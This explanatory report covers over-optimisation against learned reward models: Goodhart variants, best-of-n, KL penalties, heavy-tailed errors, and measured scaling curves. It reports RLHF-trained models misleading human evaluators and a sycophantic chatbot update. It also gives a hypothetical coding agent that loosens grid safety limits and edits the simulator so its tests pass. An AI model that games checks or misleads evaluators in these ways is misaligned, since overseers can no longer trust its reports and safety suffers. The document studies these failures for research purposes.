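# Over-optimisation against learned reward models and the role of sampling temperature

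## Reward models, search and the meanings of temperature

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate output and returns a number estimating how much people would approve of that output. Developers build reward models because human judgement is slow and costly, while a network can score millions of outputs. Chatbot companies train their language models to produce high-scoring answers, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers use similar networks to score generated images and the behaviour of robots.

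A reward model's score is only an estimate of quality. Some outputs score well because they are good and others because the estimate is too high, and a harder search for high scores finds more of both. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. How soon this happens depends partly on the search method. Several methods have a setting, called the temperature, that controls how strongly they favour high scores. Language models have another setting of the same name that does something else.

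### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Ratings out of ten would carry more information in principle, but they are noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received ratings across the whole scale.

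Developers turn the comparisons into scores with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on training language models from feedback, derives it in two steps. Give each answer a strength p greater than zero, and let the chance that a judge picks A over B be A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Then write each strength as exp(r), so that r can be any number, positive or negative, which is what a neural network naturally puts out. The result is:

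P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to leave cooked rice out overnight, and the two candidate answers are "No" and "Yes". The reward model scores "No" at 2 and "Yes" at 0. The formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88, so the model predicts that a person would pick "No" 88% of the time. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.13 if the person picked "No" and 2.13 if the person picked "Yes". After each batch of comparisons, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

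The reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 100 give the same 88% probability as scores of 2 and 0. Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so the reward model could add a different constant for every prompt without changing any prediction. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. Developers usually choose a zero point after training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, shifted the scores so that answers written by OpenAI's labelers averaged zero.

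The same paper reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, producing 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model was a language model of 6 billion parameters whose last layer, which predicts the next word, was replaced with one that outputs a single number. It predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings it had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of new labelers with 69.6%. The labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The method has changed little since. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an NVIDIA reward model with the same objective, built on a 72-billion-parameter network, and *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the same formula for pairs of images.

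An accuracy of 72%, against a human ceiling of about 73%, is less reassuring than it looks because the test answers came from the same sort of source as the training answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, points out that the reward model trains on a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of outputs. A search for high scores can select outputs outside that range.

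### Two gaps

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) separates three quantities that are easily confused: the score used in training, the rating a human evaluator gives, and whether the answer is correct. From here on, this report calls the reward model's score the proxy reward and the quality people actually want the true reward. Human approval lies between them, with a gap between it and each of the other two.

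*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a paper from OpenAI, gives an example of a reward model's scores diverging from human preferences. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model favoured longer summaries more strongly than the labelers did. More data and larger models reduce this kind of error, but slowly. In the paper's experiments, doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

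A reward model's accuracy can also hide the gap between proxy reward and answer quality. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on comparisons with a share of the labels swapped at random. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. With half swapped, the labels carried no information, and selecting the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers did no better than picking one at random. The proxy reward of the selected answers still rose steadily with the number of candidates, because the maximum of a larger sample is higher on average, whatever the scores measure. A rising proxy reward is therefore not evidence of improvement.

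The gap between approval and true reward has a different cause, human error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. On the questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other.

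These effects are large, but there are some caveats. Evaluators had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and would presumably have missed less with more time. In the programming task, the training reward came from two simple tests, chosen to mimic how people check code, instead of a learned model. The language models were also small by current standards. Other evidence points in the same direction, though. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF pushed the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating above 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common. A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users to an absurd degree, then withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that users in trial comparisons had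 preferred the update, and only expert testers had thought it "felt off".

Human approval is also an unstable target. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and justify their choices, but on some trials showed them the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and many wrote a justification for the swapped answer. This suggests that many of the original choices had little basis, though it doesn't prove that they were bad.

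No method of search can close the gap between human approval and true reward. Even if a reward model predicted approval perfectly, a search against it would find the answers that people approve of most, including persuasive wrong answers. A weaker search would find fewer of these, but only because it would find fewer high-scoring answers of any kind. The judging itself has to improve, through more time, better-informed judges or a check against known facts.

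Most experiments on over-optimisation leave out this gap. Asking people about every output is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and scored the selected outputs with both the gold and proxy models. The gold model's scores are correct by definition, so such an experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its source of labels but cannot measure human judges' mistakes. The meaning of "gold" varies a little between papers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an ideal reward, unavailable in practice, that matches users' preferences perfectly.

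### Measuring how far a search has moved

Every search starts from a reference model, the language model as it was before any selection or training against the proxy. The usual measure of how far the search has moved away from it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each possible output, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average over the new probabilities:

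KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) × ln(new(y) / old(y))

Suppose the reference model answers the rice question with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, and after optimisation it gives each answer half the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If nothing had changed, the divergence would be zero. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37 instead of 0.51, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

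Nobody can list every possible paragraph, so researchers estimate the sum. They generate answers from the optimised model, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how much optimisation two different methods have done, because a model can drift far in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour.

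### Ways of searching

The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the reference model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The language model itself does not change. In the rice example, best-of-4 returns "No" unless all four draws are "Yes", so the share of "No" rises from 10% to 34%. The standard formula for the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. By this measure, even a very large number of draws moves the distribution only modestly. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. The rice question has only two possible answers, so ties are very common, and the true divergence for best-of-4 is 0.22 nats.

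Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, over many thousands of rounds. To stop the model from wandering off, developers commonly subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where β sets the price of each nat. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those that the reward model has trained on. Not everyone still uses it. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, several recipes of 2026 have dropped it, among them those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He also observes that rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly,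 are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models.

Other methods work on one output at a time. Hill climbing starts from an answer, makes a small change, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats until no change helps. Gradient ascent instead uses calculus to compute which direction of change would raise the score fastest, and adjusts the output in that direction. This suits outputs made of continuous numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the joint angles of a robot arm, but it is harder to apply to text because there is nothing halfway between two words.

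Random sampling draws outputs in fixed proportions that favour higher scores, rather than looking for the highest score. The usual target is the tilted distribution, which multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(proxy reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to one. This distribution is also the exact optimum of the penalised objective above. One way to sample from it is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which resembles hill climbing except that it sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score.

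### β, T and annealing

The β in the tilted distribution is the reward temperature. It divides the reward, so a small β magnifies differences in score and makes the search greedy, while a large β leaves the outputs close to those of the reference model.

The decoding temperature T controls how a language model samples tokens and does not involve reward. Before choosing each token, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every candidate token. It divides the logits by T and converts the results into probabilities. A low T concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest logits, and at T = 0 the model always picks the top token. A high T spreads probability more evenly across the candidates.

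The rice question shows the difference because each answer is one word, treated here as a single token for simplicity. The reference model gives "No" a probability of 10%, and the reward model scores "No" 2 points above "Yes".

| Value of the temperature | Share of "No" when it is β (with T = 1) | Share of "No" when it is T (no reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 1 | 45% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 1% |

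The two columns nearly agree at a value of 2, but this is a coincidence. Lowering β favours the answer that the reward model scores higher, while lowering T favours the answer that the language model was already more likely to give, which in this example is the opposite one. If the reward model's scores were mistakenly swapped, lowering β would push towards "Yes", and the T column would not change.

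T still affects a search because it changes which candidates are likely to be drawn. With T = 0.5, best-of-4 on the rice question returns "No" about 5% of the time, compared with 34% with T = 1. With T = 0, all the draws are identical, so ranking them with the reward model has no effect. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual range for generating candidates. Sampling at any T other than 1 in effect replaces the reference model with a sharper or flatter version of itself, so two best-of-n results with the same n may not be comparable if the researchers drew their candidates at different T.

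Annealing means changing a temperature on a schedule during a run. A search against a reward model starts with a large β, so that it explores widely, and β is lowered step by step until the search is nearly greedy. Some RLHF systems also adjust β during training, but they do so to keep the KL divergence near a target. Lambert describes a controller from the first work to apply RLHF to language models, which raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per step.

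Papers use β and λ in different ways, which can reverse the apparent meaning of a result. From here on, β always divides the reward, so a small β means greedy. The InstructGPT paper uses β in the same sense, as the coefficient on the KL penalty, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues write λ for the same quantity. Other authors use β or λ for the inverse, which multiplies the reward, so a large value means greedy. In Gao and colleagues, β_bon and β_RL are coefficients of fitted curves that describe how the gold reward departs from a steady rise, and are not temperatures.

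## How hard search finds a reward model's errors

An answer's proxy reward is its true reward plus an error, and the top-scoring answer usually ranks first partly because of each. How much each contributes depends on how large the errors get, whether they are related to quality, and which answers the search can reach.

### The winner's curse

When several oil companies bid for drilling rights, the winner tends to be the one that most overestimated how much oil is in the ground, and it pays too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the same thing happens in decisions generally. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all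 worth zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high.

Real answers do differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as overrated. Suppose that true rewards and errors are both normally distributed around zero and independent of each other. If they have the same variance, symmetry settles the matter: the two parts are interchangeable, so on average each makes up half of any given proxy reward. For unequal variances, the best straight-line prediction of the true reward from the proxy has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the proxy's variance. The covariance is just Var(true), because an independent error adds nothing to it, and the proxy's variance is Var(true) + Var(error). With normal distributions no curve predicts better than the straight line,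 so:

expected true reward = proxy reward × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

Best-of-n selects on the proxy reward alone, so the formula holds for the answer it returns. If both variances are 1, the proxy has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so with n = 1,000 the winning proxy reward averages 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. The true reward averages half of that, 2.3. A developer who trusted the score would think the answer twice as good as it is, but the answer would still be far better than a random one, which averages zero.

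More noise makes the search less efficient. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true rewards, only a fifth of the proxy reward is true reward, and best-of-1,000 gives a proxy reward of 7.2 and a true reward of 1.4. More draws help slowly, because the largest of n normal draws averages at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites. If the errors and true rewards have equal variances, going from a thousand draws to a million raises the expected true reward from 2.3 to 3.4.

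The same arithmetic appears in animal breeding, where the gain in the next generation equals the parents' advantage multiplied by the heritable share of the variation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies this "breeder's equation" to systems that generate candidate changes, test them and keep the best. It also warns about the rules for accepting changes. If a change makes a system 1 point worse and the test has noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the noise averages 1.53 points, so the harmful change appears to help by about half a point on average.

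Even so, in the Gaussian model with independent errors, a harder search never lowers the expected true reward, which is a fixed fraction of the proxy and so rises with it. Gao and colleagues, who derive the formula, point this out because true reward did eventually fall in their own experiments, so something outside this model must have caused the fall.

### How true reward can fall

Large errors in a reward model do damage only if they are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, best-of-n does no harm if the reward model overrates every answer by the same amount.

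Suppose a chatbot's answers to some prompt fall into three classes:

| Class | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 0.8999 | 0 | 0 |
| Good answers | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploits | 0.0001 | 6 | −3 |

The reward model is exactly right about 9,999 answers in 10,000 and badly wrong about the other one, which is an exploit. Best-of-n returns an exploit if at least one of the n draws is an exploit, which has probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. It returns an ordinary answer only if all n draws are ordinary, which has probability 0.8999ⁿ, and otherwise returns a good answer. For n = 1,000, this gives 90.5% good answers and 9.5% exploits, and an average true reward of 0.905 × 2 − 0.095 × 3 = 1.52.

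| n | Good answers | Exploits | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 0.1% | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.04 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 2.38 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 4.53 | −1.16 |

True reward peaks at 1.97, at n = 57. By then the draws almost always include a good answer, and further draws mainly raise the chance of an exploit. Beyond about 4,500 draws, the selected answer is worse on average than a single random draw.

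This reward model would do very well in ordinary testing. On answers drawn from the reference model, its scores correlate with the true rewards at 0.99. When two answers come from different classes, it ranks them correctly 99.9% of the time. About four in five test sets of 1,000 comparisons would contain no exploit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar small example, in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training.

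*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) names both situations. The Gaussian model is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. The paper argues that only a perfect measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can discount each score for its expected error. The discount corrects the expected values, but it may not change which answer is chosen. If every score is equally noisy, it shrinks all of them by the same fraction, and the same answer still ranks first.

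The three-class example is extremal Goodhart, in which selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, the measure is a simplification that fitted the cases people had seen but fits worse further out. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a search will then favour answers that are far too long. They report seeing this in other experiments. In the second, the world works differently at the extremes. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the damage at a given reading is worse than past readings would suggest.

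*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures often come with little or no warning. In the table, for example, proxy and true reward are within 0.1 of each other up to n = 100, so someone who checked only that far would reasonably conclude that the reward model was working.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two further categories. Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal, such as a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. In the standard example, which may be untrue, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding them. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments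 because the models were too weak for such strategies, and they warned that their results might not hold for models capable of them.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In the three-class example, finding the exploits lowers true reward because they are worse than ordinary answers. But true reward can also fall back when the reward model's errors are unrelated to quality, if some of those errors are large enough.

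The result of hard search depends on how quickly large errors in the reward model become rare. People's heights have a light tail, since many people are over two metres tall but nobody is over three. Wealth has a heavy tail, which means that extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. If two strangers have a combined wealth of ten billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it, and the other could be anyone. Similarly, when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, one enormous error accounts for nearly all of a very high proxy reward, and the answer could be of any quality. With normal errors, which have a light tail, an answer with a very high proxy reward is most likely good but also overrated.

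El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error distribution determines how badly optimisation goes wrong. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that optimisation stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, because the most extreme scores then mostly belong to extremely good outcomes.

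*Whether or Where?* (2026) tests this for best-of-n with simulated rewards and up to 512 draws. With normal errors, true reward never fell. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levelled off. With errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tails get heavier as its parameter ν gets smaller, true reward rose and then fell for ν between 2.5 and 6 at every level of correlation tested.

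With ν = 30, it never fell, although this distribution is also heavy-tailed and the theory predicts an eventual fall. In the theory, the gain from selection shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30, where reaching 0.5 would take about a billion draws. Whether a tail is mathematically heavy may therefore matter less in practice than whether its effects appear within the sampling budget.

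### Catastrophic Goodhart

A KL penalty is meant to protect against over-optimisation by keeping the trained model close to the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, because a trained model can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

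A model can raise its average proxy reward with little divergence by giving extreme answers very occasionally. Suppose that one answer in a million has an error above 1,000, and one in ten billion has an error above 100,000. If a model gives an answer from the first group 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by 10 or more, and the divergence is about 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) = 0.08 nats. If it instead gives an answer from the more extreme group once in 10,000 times, the gain is still at least 10, but the divergence drops to about 0.001 nats. If this pattern continues for rarer and more extreme answers, the divergence goes towards zero while the gain stays the same.

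This doesn't work when the errors have light tails. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of an error above 1,000 is around e^(−500,000), and giving answers with errors that large 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

The true reward of these models is no better than the reference model's, as long as true reward has a light tail, because a small divergence cannot shift the average of a light-tailed quantity by much. This part of the argument does not require errors to be independent of true reward. When the two are independent and both light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty works, in that the optimal model's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided true reward has no upper bound.

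The heavy-tail result shows that bad models exist, but training might not find them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence would both grow, and true reward might grow with them. They are more worried about systems that hold the divergence at a target. Such a system has a limited number of nats to use on better answers or more frequent exploits. Making the exploits more extreme raises the proxy reward while adding little divergence, so there is pressure to give up quality for more severe exploits.

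One defence is to cap the reward, since a bounded reward has no heavy tail. But a cap causes problems if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. A trading program with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

To see whether any of this applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, with Starling, 16,000 sequences generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the generated text looked roughly normally distributed, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

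Sampling gives little information about the far end of a tail, so they also searched for high-scoring text directly, using gradients to suggest which tokens to swap. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, but it was extremely improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02. On this evidence, these reward models do not have the kind of tail that allows catastrophic Goodhart at low KL divergence.

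The evidence covers only two reward models, both small by current standards. The experiments measured the tail of the whole proxy reward, so the tail of the error has to be inferred from it. The search tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a better search might find worse errors. Still, the best available guess is that language reward models of this kind are light-tailed.

Best-of-n is also partly protected, because its divergence grows with n whatever the rewards look like, and it cannot put a tiny, carefully chosen weight on the most extreme answers. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the proxy reward from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of ln n for a broad family of reward distributions. The family includes some heavy-tailed distributions, but not those with power-law tails, such as the t-distribution.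 For the distributions it covers, the bound rules out enormous proxy rewards at almost no divergence, but it doesn't guarantee that the selected answers are good.

### Errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, which should not happen if real reward models have light-tailed errors and such errors do no lasting harm when they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. Whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score may also tend to make it bad. They mention other possibilities, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not.

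It is surprisingly hard to replace independence with a weaker assumption. One might hope that it would be enough for errors to be light-tailed and to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. True rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers with large errors, because a middling answer needs less luck to score 10 than an error-free answer needs to be worth 10. True reward stops growing however high the proxy goes. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, since the better of the middling answers need a smaller error to reach the top.)

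*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a more realistic version, for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers and of wrong answers both follow normal distributions, and right answers score higher on average. If the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, then best-of-n improves accuracy at first and eventually reduces it. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly:

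n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. If their standard deviation is 1.5, n* is e², or about 7. The approximation is crude for such a small n, but it shows that a modest difference in spread can determine whether best-of-100 is safe or well past its peak, even when neither distribution is heavy-tailed.

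It seems quite plausible that wrong answers would have more variable scores than correct ones, because there are many ways to be wrong and some are very convincing.

### How far a search can reach

A reward model's error does no harm if the search never reaches it. Best-of-n can only return an answer that the reference model produces at least once in n attempts, so it can make any given answer at most n times as likely as before. Kwa and colleagues' gradient-based search found the improbable sequence in 1,000 iterations. That sequence has a probability of about e^(−1,340) under Llama, so best-of-n would need something like 10⁵⁸² draws to have a decent chance of returning it.

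Reinforcement learning lies somewhere in between. It starts from the reference model, but each update builds on the last, so an answer that was very rare at the start can become common enough for later updates to reinforce it and build on it. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. Staying closer to the reference model isn't necessarily a disadvantage, though. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, perhaps partly because best-of-64 let the model visit more websites.

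A high score may mean different things depending on the method that produced it. *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens by comparing two ways of designing a rocket. In procedure A, an AI system optimises designs to meet written specifications, and a person looks at the results until one seems acceptable. In procedure B, the system also optimises against an accurate model of what the person would approve of before the person looks at the results. The opening post presents B as more worrying. In A, the person's approval is an independent check, like a test set that nobody has trained on. In B, the search has already optimised for that approval, so it may have found designs that win it for reasons unconnected with whether the rocket flies.

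Several replies dispute this. One commenter argues that local search, which improves a design by small steps, is a much stronger optimiser than random sampling, and that B would be no more worrying than A if it produced only barely acceptable designs. Another compares local search to water running downhill in the United States, which is far more likely to end up at the mouth of the Mississippi than in Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower. Working rockets are probably surrounded by nearly working ones, so small improvements lead towards them from many directions. A design that wins approval in some other way, such as by spelling out a message to the person, would be more isolated, and local search might miss it.

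In a small experiment, Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a colleague took one neural network as the true reward and trained a second on 50 points from it to serve as the proxy. They drew a million random points and took 50 gradient steps from each to increase its proxy reward. The resulting points had lower true rewards than random points with the same proxy reward.

When the researchers trained the proxy to match the slopes of the true reward instead of its values, the result reversed, and the improved points did better than random ones. This makes sense because gradient search follows slopes, and a proxy can have nearly correct values but still slope the wrong way. John Maxwell argues in the same discussion that if the errors form narrow spikes with broad bases, gradient search will climb them, while random sampling will mostly miss them.

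As a check, they drew 100 random points at a time and kept the one with the highest proxy reward. At any given proxy reward, these points should have the same true reward as other random points, and they did. This holds for best-of-n in general, because it only chooses among answers that already exist. Gradient ascent and reinforcement learning change how the answers arise, which introduces causal Goodhart. To return to Gao and colleagues' example of length, suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers take more words. Choosing the longest of several drafts will then tend to pick an informative one, but training a model to write longer answers may just add padding.

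The experiment used networks with only ten neurons per layer and was posted informally in a forum reply, so it is weak evidence about language models. Gao and colleagues' results are also more mixed. At the same proxy reward, reinforcement learning at first gave a lower true reward than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak.

### A search that can reach everything

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the limiting case, in which an AI system understands its environment perfectly and always finds the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. They assume that reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the system brings them about.

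Marklund and colleagues compare a robot controlled by an untrained neural network with a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function. The first falls over and lies there, which is useless but does no damage. The second would do all it could to bring about some arbitrary state of the world, which would probably be terrible for people. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between these two cases. A catastrophe in this sense is worse than the result of doing nothing in particular, and producing one takes competence.

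They also give a more practical example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of outages, and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could easily forbid either change once someone had thought of it, but there are too many such possibilities to list in advance.

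The main theorem puts a lower bound on how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL factor

For each outcome, a capable agent has some probability of bringing it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Attainability is the highest of these probabilities. The KL factor measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an arbitrary objective would achieve. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, and attainability is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher, because specifying even one safe outcome in detail could take terabytes, and the designer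 would need a long list of alternatives in case that outcome proved unattainable.

The weakest part of this result is its assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so the agent can't infer anything about one outcome's reward from another's. Reward models are useful because they generalise from some cases to others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known clusters, with perfect generalisation within a cluster and none between clusters. This is still very different from how neural networks generalise, and the bound could be much too pessimistic.

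A second theorem, called Goldilocks' law, concerns weaker searches. The agent maximises proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the best uninformed behaviour, much as in RLHF. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some value of β for which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline. In the three-class example, true reward similarly rises from 0.20 without selection to 1.97 at n = 57, then eventually falls to −3. The theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy and β exist, so a designer with a particular reward model cannot use it to work out how large β should be.

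## How over-optimisation has been measured

Developers cannot work out from theory how far to optimise against a particular reward model, so researchers have tried to measure it. Most follow Gao and colleagues in using a gold reward model in place of human judges.

### The original experiments

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The proxies had the same basic design but ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller proxies but left them out because they did little better than guessing. In most experiments the reference model was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters that had learned to imitate human-written answers. The gold model scored pairs of the reference model's answers, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which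 90,000 were available for training the proxies.

Gao and colleagues then searched against each proxy with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both models. They shifted the scores so that the reference model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores so that one unit was one standard deviation. With both methods, the proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward rose, levelled off and eventually fell. Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

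best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α_bon − β_bon × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α_RL − β_RL × ln d)

In both, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. It returns to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold when d is very small.

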